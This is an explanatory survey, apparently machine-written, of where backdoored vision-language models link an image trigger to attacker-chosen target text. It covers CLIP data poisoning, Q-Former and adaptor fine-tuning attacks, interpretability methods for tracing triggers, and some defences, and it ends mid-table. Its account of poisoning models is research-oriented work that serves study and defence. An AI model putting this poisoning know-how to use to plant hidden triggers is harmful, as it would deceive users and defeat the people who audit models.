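# How an image trigger is linked to target text inside a backdoored vision-language model

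## How a picture reaches a language model, and what a backdoor adds

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, such as a caption or the answer to a question. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model. The model answers normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains a particular visual pattern, called the trigger, it writes words that an attacker chose in advance, called the target text. Researchers disagree about where in the network the trigger is linked to the target text.

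Most models in this literature have the same three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), an adaptor converts those vectors into a format the language model accepts, and the language model writes the text. Adaptors differ a good deal between models, which matters when the trigger occupies a small corner of the picture.

### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5, an open model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is the simpler case. The software pads a photograph to a square, scales it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The image encoder then computes one feature vector per patch. This encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks (one for images, one for text) trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The encoder's many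 layers combine information from different patches, so a patch's final vector depends on more than its own pixels.

Next comes the adaptor. In the original LLaVA it was a single matrix, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes as

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's feature vectors, $W$ is the matrix that training adjusts, and $H_v$ is the result. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues swapped the matrix for a two-layer network and got somewhat better scores. Either way the adaptor handles every patch on its own. 576 vectors go in and 576 come out, each as long as the vectors by which the language model represents words. These outputs are the visual tokens. A visual token need not stand for any word; it only has to fit the slot.

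*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a different adaptor, the Q-Former. It is a small transformer with 32 learned vectors, called queries, that are the same for every picture. In every second block the queries draw information from the encoder's features, and they also exchange information with one another. A CLIP encoder produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, while the Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. A last linear layer converts these 32 vectors to the language model's format. Li and colleagues describe the Q-Former as an information bottleneck. They trained it on images paired with captions, so that it passes on whatever helps to predict the text and drops the rest. An unmodified Q-Former would probably drop a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph.

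### What becomes of location

In LLaVA-1.5, information about an object mostly stays in the tokens that cover it. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced those tokens, about 8% of the total, with an average visual token. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, success at drawing a box around the object fell from 35% to 6%, and success at naming it fell from 58% to 19%. When they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead, the figures were 35% and 57%.

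Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a patch's row and column from its vector. The classifiers worked on vectors from the encoder's early layers, largely failed on those from its last layers, and worked again inside the language model, best at around layer 12. The language model apparently rebuilds the grid from the order of the tokens, helped by a signal that survives at the four corners. So a patch's content keeps its place in the sequence even though its vector hardly records its position in the image. An investigator can identify which four of the 576 patches a 20-by-20-pixel trigger in the corner of a 336-pixel image would touch.

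A Q-Former's 32 outputs can't be matched to places in the picture by counting, because each may draw on the whole picture. In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about location the outputs keep. They divided images into a three-by-three grid, wrote captions that put an object in one of the nine cells, and trained a linear classifier on the Q-Former's output to tell true captions from false ones. With BLIP-2's Q-Former frozen, the classifier got 69% right, where guessing gives 50%. When they trained the Q-Former along with the classifier, it got 81%. On the harder task of predicting an object's coordinates, the same change raised the score from 30 to 72. *DeCo* (2024) reports a consistent result, with a Q-Former type of adaptor averaging 40.9 over six spatial tasks and a plain linear one averaging 56.4.

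The jump after training matters more for backdoors because it shows that thirty-two tokens can hold location information, even though ordinary pretraining does little to make the Q-Former encode it. An attacker who fine-tunes the Q-Former on images with a trigger can train it to do so, at least for one pattern.

### From visual tokens to words

The language model receives visual tokens and text as one sequence. BLIP-2 puts the visual tokens before the text. In LLaVA-1.5, according to *LLaVA-Mini* (2025), a fixed system prompt comes first, then the visual tokens, then the user's question. The model treats visual and text tokens alike, as vectors at numbered positions that it updates layer by layer.

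Attention is the step at which information moves from one position to another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, the paper that introduced the defence CleanSight, write the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ as

$$\alpha_{i,j}^{\ell,h} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(t_i^{\ell-1}W_Q^{\ell,h})(t_j^{\ell-1}W_K^{\ell,h})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

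Here $t_i^{\ell-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ from the previous layer. Multiplying it by the matrix $W_Q$ gives the query, which in effect describes the information position $i$ draws on. Multiplying the vector at position $j$ by $W_K$ gives a key, which describes the information available at position $j$. The product of query and key is large when they match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each of these vectors, keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The model then mixes information from the positions in those proportions.

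The superscripts mark the head and layer where this happens. A head, $h$, is one of several copies of the calculation that run in parallel, each with its own matrices, so one head may link a noun to its adjective while another links a word to a patch. A layer, $\ell$, consists of a set of these heads followed by a small network that processes each position separately. The seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers.

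The attention weights add up to one, so any extra weight on the visual tokens has to come from other tokens, usually the text. A weight measures how much one position draws on another, but not what information it takes, so a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little.

In LLaVA-1.5, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *What's in the Image?* (2024) notes that this lets the question and answer use information from the visual tokens, but not the other way round. The language model therefore processes the visual tokens the same way whatever the user asks, and any signal they carry from the trigger does not depend on the question.

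The answer comes out one token at a time (a token being a word or a piece of one). The last position's final vector yields a probability for every entry in the vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. For an image $x$, a question $q$ and an answer $o_1, \dots, o_K$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(o_{1:K} \mid x, q) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(o_k \mid o_{<k}, x, q)$$

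where $o_{<k}$ stands for everything written so far. A fixed phrase has an advantage here. Once its first words are on the page they help to predict the remaining ones, so the picture may matter far more for the opening of the target text than for its end.

### The vocabulary of backdoors

A trigger may be a local patch, like the 20-by-20-pixel squares in *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), or a faint pattern over the whole image. Images that contain a trigger are called triggered, and all others are called clean.

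A replacement backdoor substitutes the target text for the normal answer, while an insertion backdoor keeps the normal answer and adds the target text to it. Several of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues reproduced use replacement, so the model answers any question about a triggered image with "You have been hacked lol." TrojVLM uses insertion, and one of its target texts is the single word "banana", which appears in an otherwise accurate caption. Insertion is more demanding because the visual tokens have to convey both the trigger and the rest of the scene.

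The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images for which the output contains the target text. ASR doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the output. If the target text is "banana", a model that writes only that word scores as well as one that includes it in a good caption. Lyu and colleagues therefore also deleted the target text from each output and graded what remained.

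A backdoor arises during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an already trained model to a new task. Suppose some of the training examples pair an image containing the trigger with an answer containing the target text, and the rest are ordinary. The model fits all of them best by learning to produce the target text when the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. Researchers have to search the network for this link because nobody wrote it in as a rule.

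### Frozen parts cannot have learned the link

Fine-tuning rarely changes the whole model. Developers often freeze the encoder and the language model (keep their weights fixed) and train only the adaptor, which takes less compute. Freezing them can also help attackers avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues point out that the encoders and language models of open VLMs are public, so a defender can compare a suspect copy with the official files and spot any change.

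A frozen part of the model computes the same function after the attack as before it, so any explanation of the link must place what the model learned from the attack in the weights that training changed. In TrojVLM, only the Q-Former changed. The language model that writes "banana" has the same weights it had before the attack, when it never wrote the word unprompted.

Frozen parts can still contribute to the backdoor. An ordinary encoder already gives a patch with a black square different features from a patch of sky, and an ordinary language model can already write "banana" if its input pushes it that way, so the trained adaptor only has to connect the two. Li and colleagues call the Q-Former's outputs soft visual prompts, and a prompt can steer a model whose weights stay fixed. A Q-Former evidently has enough capacity to make a frozen language model produce a fixed phrase, since TrojVLM's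 ASR on BLIP-2 was above 0.97 on every dataset, although Liu and colleagues suspected that it might lack the capacity to control even the length of a frozen model's answers. The link can also be visible outside the adaptor. When the visual tokens differ, the states inside the frozen language model differ too, and an investigator may well find the clearest trace of the trigger there.

The table shows what the main studies trained. LoRA modules are small sets of added weights that adjust a layer while its original weights stay fixed. A language model with LoRA modules no longer counts as frozen.

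| Study | Part trained | Where the attack can have put the link |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on CLIP | The encoder | The encoder; CLIP has no part that writes text |
| Lyu and colleagues (TrojVLM) | Q-Former | The adaptor only |
| Zhang and colleagues, main experiments | Adaptor of LLaVA-1.5 | The adaptor only |
| Zhang and colleagues, variant | LoRA modules | The layers that carry the modules |
| *BackdoorVLM*, default setting | Adaptor and language model | Either, or both |

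The last row comes from *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares many attacks under common conditions. The benchmark also includes the most direct test of whether any one part of the model is essential. With a patch as the trigger and a fixed refusal as the target text, training only the encoder gave an ASR of 99.8%, and training only the language model gave 99.6%. When the target text was added to the end of a normal answer, the figures were 86.8% and 91.6%, and training the whole model raised the ASR to 100%.

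Fine-tuning can build the link between trigger and target text in any part of the model whose weights it updates, so a finding about a model with a trained adaptor may not hold for one with a trained encoder. If fine-tuning updated several parts at once, only experiments on the finished model can show which of them contain the link.

### Three questions and four views

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues asked what the visual features focus on, how the model prepares those features for interaction with text, and how the trigger is linked to the target text. They offered partial answers for their own attack, and later work on other models has produced differing answers.

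One view is that the link between trigger and target text lies in the image encoder, which gives triggered images features that already represent the attacker's chosen content. A second is that the link lies in the visual tokens covering the trigger, and that the language model needs little else from the picture to produce the target text. A third is that the trigger works by drawing attention away from the question and towards its own tokens. A fourth is that the link lies in the language model's own representations, where the visual cue becomes a preference for particular words.

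## Methods for tracing a trigger through the network

Each of the four views implies something researchers could check inside the network. If the link lay in the image encoder, the encoder's output for a triggered image would already resemble its output for the attacker's chosen content. If the trigger worked by drawing attention, cutting the extra attention would stop the model from producing the target text. Nearly all the methods for these checks come from work on models without backdoors, and that work also provides a baseline of normal behaviour.

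Some methods record what happens while the model runs, and others change part of the computation and measure the effect on the answer. Recording can establish only correlation. This is a serious limit when studying a backdoor, because a trigger such as a black square in a photograph alters vectors in every layer, including many that have no influence on the target text.

### Recording a run

Grad-CAM produces a heat map over an image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced it for convolutional networks, an older kind of image model, and researchers can apply it to a vision transformer by laying the patch vectors out on their grid. They choose a word, such as "banana", and take its logit $y$, the score the model gives the word before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the $k$-th number in the vector at row $i$ and column $j$, they compute

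$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The derivative is the rate at which the word's logit rises as one number in one cell rises. Averaging it over the cells gives a weight $w_k$ for each entry of the vector. The heat at a cell, $L_{ij}$, is the weighted sum of that cell's numbers, with negative sums set to zero.

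A highlighted cell in the map contains features that, on average across the image, raise the word's score. A small trigger may supply only four of the 576 terms in each average. The map also covers only one word and drops negative values, so it can't show a trigger that works partly by suppressing the normal answer.

Heat maps like these, called saliency maps, can look convincing even when they have little to do with the model. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One compares a trained model's map with the map from an untrained copy that has random weights, and the other compares it with the map from a copy trained on shuffled labels. A map that explains the model should look quite different in both cases. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods they tested fully passed. Some maps resembled the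 output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Grad-CAM, a more detailed variant of Grad-CAM, among the methods that fail sanity checks, but that result doesn't necessarily apply to plain Grad-CAM. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these checks depends on the task and the data. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed, although it had failed earlier. A triggered photograph is similar because it contains both a scene and a trigger. A researcher can run the check by drawing the map for "banana" on a clean model and on the backdoored one.

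*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the heatmap for TrojVLM highlighted both the trigger in the upper left corner and the relevant parts of the scene. This is weak evidence about how the trigger is linked to the target text, because the trigger is the only difference between a triggered image and its clean copy. Any working method would have to highlight it, wherever in the network the link was.

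### Attention maps and attention sinks

An attention map shows the weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ that a text position gives to the visual tokens, often averaged over heads or layers. Since *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), researchers have disputed whether a large weight means a large influence. That paper found only a weak correlation between attention weights and other measures of importance in recurrent text models, an older design. Its experiments also replaced the weights with very different ones without changing the output, as *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts. *Attention is not not Explanation* replied that the substitute weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones.

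*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that the largest attention weight often mattered more to a model's decision than a smaller one, but in many cases had little effect. These results don't transfer directly to transformers, and even in 2019 the correlation between attention weight and influence on the decision was stronger in non-recurrent models. But *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found attention an unreliable guide to information flow in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles sound and video, so it used interventions.

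It is well documented that VLMs can attend to tokens that don't influence their output. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that LLaVA-1.5 gives large attention weights to the same few visual tokens, mostly in the background, whatever word it is processing. They called these tokens visual attention sinks, because language models treat punctuation and the start-of-text marker in much the same way. A sink is easy to recognise from its vector. In the seven-billion-parameter model, entry 1415 or entry 2533 is at least 20 times the root mean square of the vector's entries, and the same entries are oversized for the start-of-text marker.

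When Kang and colleagues stopped text positions from drawing on the sinks, performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of random visual tokens caused a marked drop. They also measured the size of a token's whole contribution, content included,

$$\left\lVert \alpha_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV} \right\rVert$$

where $x_j$ is the token's vector and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from it. The sinks contributed much less than other visual tokens in spite of their large weights.

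Attention sinks occur in plain areas of an image, such as a patch of sky, so high attention to a trigger placed there is suspicious only if a clean model lacks it. The attention is evidence that the trigger influences the answer only if the token's contribution is also large or if blocking the token changes the answer.

Researchers disagree about sinks that begin in the image encoder. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that patches with unusually long vectors in the encoder also draw attention in the language model, and argues that they matter there. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores them and develops its own sinks after layer 2. Part of the argument that they matter relies on the average attention they receive, and that measure is in doubt. An attacker who trains the encoder might well give the trigger's patches long vectors,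 but it is unclear whether that alone would make a language model attend to them.

### Reading internal vectors

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. If a probe separates triggered images from clean ones at layer 10, that layer contains information about the trigger in an easily readable form, although the model may not use it.

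In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten VLMs pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The models sometimes answered "yellow". Probes a tenth of the way through the network identified the colour shown with an AUC above 0.86 in every model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They worked almost equally well whether the model then answered "blue" or "yellow". How strongly a model encoded the colour predicted its answer barely better than chance (AUC 0.528).

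The problem is probably worse with triggers, since a probe is likely to detect a black square even in a model with no backdoor.

The logit lens shows which words a middle layer already favours. Normally only the last layer's vector goes through the output matrix $E$ that scores the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix early:

$$P^{\ell} = \operatorname{softmax}(E h^{\ell})$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the vector at the last position after layer $\ell$. (Many versions normalise the vector first.) Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied it to the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B as it answered questions about photographs. Around the middle layers, the probability of the correct answer in lower case rose from almost nothing to between 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. It then sank back, and the capitalised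 form that the model actually writes rose in its place.

Tracking only "Banana" would therefore make the model's choice seem to happen later than it does, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tracked six written forms of each word. A middle layer may also represent a word in a form that the lens can't read, because training never required the middle layers to be compatible with $E$.

The layer where an answer becomes visible is also not necessarily a good place to change it. In the InternVL2 model, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added a vector that pushed the model towards the colour in the picture. Adding it at layer 3 raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.3 points at the layer where the logit lens showed that colour overtaking the usual one.

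A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a vector $r$ into many features, of which only a few are active at once:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(r - b)\big), \qquad \hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The function $\sigma$ leaves most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and researchers infer what a feature represents from the inputs that activate it. A feature that is active only on triggered images is a candidate for part of the backdoor. But $\hat{r}$ is an approximation and may omit information the backdoor uses. An SAE trained on ordinary data may also have no feature for the attacker's pattern. Researchers can also use SAEs to intervene on a model. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) suppressed backdoors in text-only models by holding suspicious features at normal values.

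### Removing tokens and blocking attention

The simplest intervention is token ablation, in which the researcher deletes or overwrites some visual tokens and runs the model again. If the target text disappears when the tokens over the trigger are removed, the backdoor depends on information in those tokens. If the model still produces the target text when only those tokens remain, they are enough to activate the backdoor.

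Researchers usually overwrite a token with zeros, which a photograph does not normally produce. If the model then fails, it may have lost information, or it may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training. A mean visual token is a milder replacement. For a backdoor, the best replacement is the token from the same position in the clean copy of the image, which is already available and is exactly what the model would have received without the trigger. Some of the trigger may still remain, because the encoder mixes patches and neighbouring tokens may carry traces of it. In a model with a Q-Former, no token corresponds to the corner of the image that contains the trigger.

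An ablation also needs a control in which the researcher removes the same number of other tokens in the same way. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that replacing random tokens did almost no harm, while Kang and colleagues saw a marked drop when they blocked random tokens. The experiments used different tasks, so they don't show whether replacement or blocking does less damage, but they do show that random removal isn't always harmless.

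Attention knock-out leaves every token in place and closes a route between positions. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues did this by adding a term $M_{i,j}$ to the attention score before the softmax:

$$M_{i,j} = -\infty \ \text{ if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S$$

Here $S$ is the set of positions that supply information and $T$ is the set that would receive it. An attention score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero. The researchers blocked the flow of information from $S$ to $T$ over a window of nine layers at a time, moved the window through the network, and measured the percentage change in the probability of the correct answer.

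In LLaVA-1.5-13B, image information reached the answer mainly through the question positions. Blocking attention from these positions to the visual tokens in a window over the first few layers cut the answer's probability by about 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 cut the probability by about 21% on four of the six question types. The early drop came mostly from blocking patches outside the objects relevant to the question, and the later drop mostly from blocking patches that contained them. In the middle layers, blocking attention from the last position to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Blocking attention from the last position directly to the visual tokens changed little, except for a slight effect on open questions about an attribute. Three other LLaVA-type models showed similar patterns.

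A large drop shows that the model normally uses a route, but a small drop doesn't show that the route carries no information, since the same information may arrive another way. Knock-out also shifts the blocked attention onto other positions. Changing attention on a large scale can break a model. When Kang and colleagues shifted attention from sinks to other visual tokens in every head of LLaVA-1.5, rather than only in selected heads, the model could not generate responses and its scores fell to zero. If the target text disappears after a defence changes attention, checking that the model can still describe a clean image helps rule out this kind of failure.

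### Copying states from one run to another

Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. To study a backdoor, a researcher can run the model on a clean photograph and on the same photograph with the trigger, saving the vectors both times. They then repeat the clean run but overwrite the vectors at chosen positions and layers with those from the triggered run. If the model now writes the target text, the copied vectors were sufficient to produce it in that setting. Copying the clean vectors into the triggered run tests whether the vectors they replace are necessary for producing the target text.

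Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, measured the effect of a patch as

$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

where IE stands for indirect effect and $\Delta$ is the correct word's logit minus the incorrect word's. They adapted the method to five models from four families, which take in visual information in different ways. They damaged the visual tokens with random noise, then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time to its undamaged state. Heavy noise is another input unlike the training data. *V-SEAM* (2025) avoids it by editing an object, an attribute or a relation in the picture, and a trigger gives a researcher an even smaller edit ready-made.

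Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used real pairs. They copied states from a run on an image of a yellow banana into a run on an image of a blue one and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". They tested nine models with 100 images each, patching at the layer they had identified with the logit lens. The table gives the number of changed answers for five of the models.

| Model | All positions patched | Visual tokens only | Text tokens only |
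|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2, 8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

The visual tokens carried nearly the whole effect in the LLaVA models and about 70% of it in the smaller Qwen2-VL, where the text tokens alone still had almost no effect. Patching only the last position, the usual practice in text-only models, changed at most 1% of answers. An investigator who patched only that position in a backdoored VLM could wrongly conclude that the chosen layer plays no part in the backdoor.

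These results are hard to reconcile with the knock-out results. If information from the picture reaches the answer through the question, overwriting the question's positions should affect the answer. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the transfer into the question seems mostly complete soon after layer 10, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched later, at about layer 20. One possible explanation is that a patch changes a single layer, so the visual tokens can supply the original colour again in later layers, while knock-out blocks a route for nine layers. Another is that the tasks differ, since asking for a banana's colour is close to the open attribute questions for which Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found some direct flow. Neither explanation has been tested directly. A claim about where a trigger's signal travels would be safer if both methods supported it.

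In an ordinary LLaVA model, information from the image also takes on a linguistic form as it passes through the layers. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) estimated how much of the information that predicts the answer is available only from the visual side. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this share declined with depth, while the language-only share rose sharply in the late layers. We should therefore expect a strong trace of the trigger in a late layer's language representations even if an earlier part of the model linked the trigger to the target text.

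Redundancy also complicates patching. When Liu, Zhong and colleagues restored groups of blocks together, the joint effect was on average only 32% of the sum of the blocks' separate effects, because the blocks carried overlapping information. Some blocks supported the right answer on one set of images and the wrong one on another, so averaging over both sets could hide their effects. This is a reason to analyse clean and triggered images separately when studying a backdoor.

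Some published patching results deserve little weight. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) reports that patching corrected 23% of LLaVA-1.5's errors and attributes the largest effects to cross-attention layers in the middle and later parts of the model. But LLaVA-1.5 has no cross-attention layers, and the layers Thube singles out, 7 and 8 of 32, are early.

No published study appears to have applied activation patching to a visual backdoor in a VLM that writes text. The nearest precedent is *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which patched text-only models with text triggers. In most of its cases, information about the trigger gathered at the trigger's last token within the early layers. In a one-billion-parameter model with a German trigger, it formed at an earlier token and moved to the last one around layer 12. An image trigger might behave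 differently. In LLaVA-1.5, a trigger in the upper left corner of the image comes first among the visual tokens, so all later ones can attend to it, and its signal could spread over hundreds of positions before the question begins.

### Comparing two models on two inputs

Each method here gives a number that is hard to interpret alone. A trigger may draw attention because it is a conspicuous square, and a fine-tuned model may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Zeng and colleagues separate these effects by running both a clean model and a backdoored model on a clean input and a triggered input.

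They measure the margin $g$, which is the logit of the attacker's target minus the logit of the normal answer. A positive margin means that the target beats the normal answer. Suppose the margins for "banana" came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Poisoned model | −3.9 | +6.0 |

The trigger effect is the change the trigger causes in the clean model, $-3.8 - (-4.0) = 0.2$. The weight effect is the change that poisoning causes on a clean input, $-3.9 - (-4.0) = 0.1$. The interaction is the trigger's effect in the poisoned model minus its effect in the clean one:

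$$I = \big(6.0 - (-3.9)\big) - \big(-3.8 - (-4.0)\big) = 9.9 - 0.2 = 9.7$$

The three add up to the total shift of 10, and the interaction accounts for 97% of it.

Real backdoors can look much like this. In Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model, Zeng and colleagues tested three attacks in which the poisoned training examples carried the attacker's label, and the interaction made up at least 86.6% of the shift. As they acknowledge, this partly follows from the definition of a backdoor, which has to stay inactive without its trigger. Their tasks were also controlled and classification-style, with the model picking a label. A VLM's target text may be a whole sentence, and a margin for its first word gives little information about the rest.

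The design is more useful when it is used to measure something inside the network, such as the attention a corner token receives or the strength of an SAE feature. The comparison is cleanest if the clean model had the same fine-tuning without the triggered examples. Otherwise, it mixes the effects of ordinary training with those of the attack. A large interaction still doesn't show where the link is, since it can also appear inside a frozen language model such as TrojVLM's.

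## The view that the link is made in the image encoder

On the first view, the image encoder links the trigger to the target text. If the target text mentions a banana, for example, the encoder gives a street photograph containing the trigger roughly the features it would give a photograph of a banana. The adaptor and language model then process those features as usual and produce a caption that mentions a banana, so neither needs to have learned anything about the trigger.

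This view comes from research on CLIP, whose image encoder is used in LLaVA and many other VLMs. CLIP doesn't generate text, so most of these studies measure which caption a triggered image matches. Only a few put the poisoned encoder into a model that generates text.

### Why a poisoned encoder moves every triggered image

CLIP's image encoder $f_V$ turns a picture $x$ into a single vector, and its text encoder $f_T$ turns a caption $t$ into a vector of the same length. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, write the score for a picture and a caption as

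$$s(x,t) = \gamma\,\frac{f_V(x)^{\top} f_T(t)}{\lVert f_V(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(t)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The factor $\gamma$ is a scale that CLIP learns in training. To classify a picture, the software scores it against captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a banana" and picks the caption with the highest score.

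The scale $\gamma$ magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose $\gamma$ is 100 and the banana caption leads the street caption by 0.05 in cosine similarity. The scores then differ by 5, and a softmax makes the banana caption about 150 times as probable. So the trigger only has to move the street picture's vector far enough for the target caption to score highest, even if the vector still isn't much like that of a banana picture.

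Training works on batches of matching pairs. For each picture $x_i$ with caption $t_i$, it lowers

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp s(x_i,t_i)}{\sum_j \exp s(x_i,t_j)}$$

together with the equivalent quantity for each caption. $L_i$ is small when a picture scores much higher with its own caption than with the others in the batch. An attacker adds pairs in which the picture contains the trigger and the caption describes the target. The pictures may otherwise have nothing in common (a bus, a dog, a kitchen), so the easiest way to raise all their scores at once is for the trigger to push any picture's vector towards the target caption. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, call this a shortcut. Their defence covers one cell of the image at a time and measures how far the vector moves, on the premise that covering the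 trigger moves it disproportionately.

A small number of poisoned pairs is enough to create the link. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, fine-tuned a public CLIP model on 500,000 image–caption pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned, with "banana" as the target. The model then classified 60% to 99.8% of triggered photographs as bananas, depending on which of six attacks was used. The most effective attack, from *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), optimises the trigger pattern instead of using a fixed square. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public set of captioned web images, and in a popular open-source CLIP model.

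CLIP normally trains both of its encoders, so the text encoder could have learned the association instead. Xiang and colleagues tested this by pairing poisoned encoders with clean ones on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where chance is about 10%. For three backdoors, a poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder put between 99.93% and 99.99% of triggered images in the target class. A clean image encoder with a poisoned text encoder put only about 9.9% there. This is strong evidence that the link was in the image encoder in those three cases. A fourth backdoor relies on a specially trained text prompt as well as the trigger, and its success fell to chance when either was missing.

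### Which parts of the encoder change

Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total, so researchers can write the picture's final vector, up to a constant and some rescaling, as a sum:

$$f_V(x) \approx \sum_{\ell,h,i} a_{\ell,h,i} + \sum_{\ell} m_{\ell}$$

Here $a_{\ell,h,i}$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ contributes from patch $i$, and $m_{\ell}$ is what that layer's MLP, a small network applied at each position, contributes. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes earlier work that used such a sum to show that some heads specialise in particular visual properties. Removing heads tied to misleading cues improved classification.

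He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, applied the same decomposition to triggered images. Local patches mainly changed the contributions of attention heads concentrated in the last layer, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly changed the MLPs in several late layers. Some heads in the last layer kept their ordinary roles, such as representing colour or location.

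The difference between the two kinds of trigger makes sense, because a patch in one corner can influence the picture's overall vector only if attention carries its information there. A faint pattern over the whole image is already present at every position, so the MLPs can process it at each one. He and colleagues also built defences that repair the changed heads' contributions or reject images for which too many heads have changed, and they report that the defences worked.

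But a large change in the last layer's contribution doesn't mean that the last layer learned the association, because the sum includes only what each part adds directly. Earlier layers might have made the representation of the trigger's patch banana-like, and the last layer's heads may only have copied it into the final vector.

Zhang, He and colleagues repaired a poisoned encoder by inserting trainable vectors into its layers, leaving all its weights fixed. They trained the vectors on ordinary labelled images while also pushing the encoder's features away from their previous values. Against BadCLIP, this reduced the ASR from 99.83% to 2.76% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.18% to 53.90%, close to the 55.34% of a model that had never been poisoned. The information needed to recognise the original scene must therefore still have been available inside the encoder, even though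 the final vector pointed to "banana". Inserting the vectors in later layers worked better than inserting them in earlier ones.

The same study proposes a reason why CLIP is so easy to poison. It measures how far a small change $\delta$ to an image moves the encoder's features:

$$\text{PR}(x,\delta) = \cos\big(f_V(x),\, f_V(x+\delta)\big)$$

A value near 1 means that the features hardly change. In the deeper layers, CLIP scored well below a similar transformer trained only on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Zhang, He and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's huge and noisy training data, from which it learns to represent many details that no particular task needs. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in their training objective.

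To examine what the changed heads represent, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C² ATTACK*, fine-tuned two CLIP-based classifiers on CIFAR-10, one on clean data and one on data with a small patch of black or white pixels as the trigger. They used TextSpan, an algorithm that describes a head's output in words, to give each of four heads its five best-fitting labels from a fixed list of concepts. The table shows how many of the five labels stayed the same when they added the trigger to the images.

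| Head | Classifier trained on clean data | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
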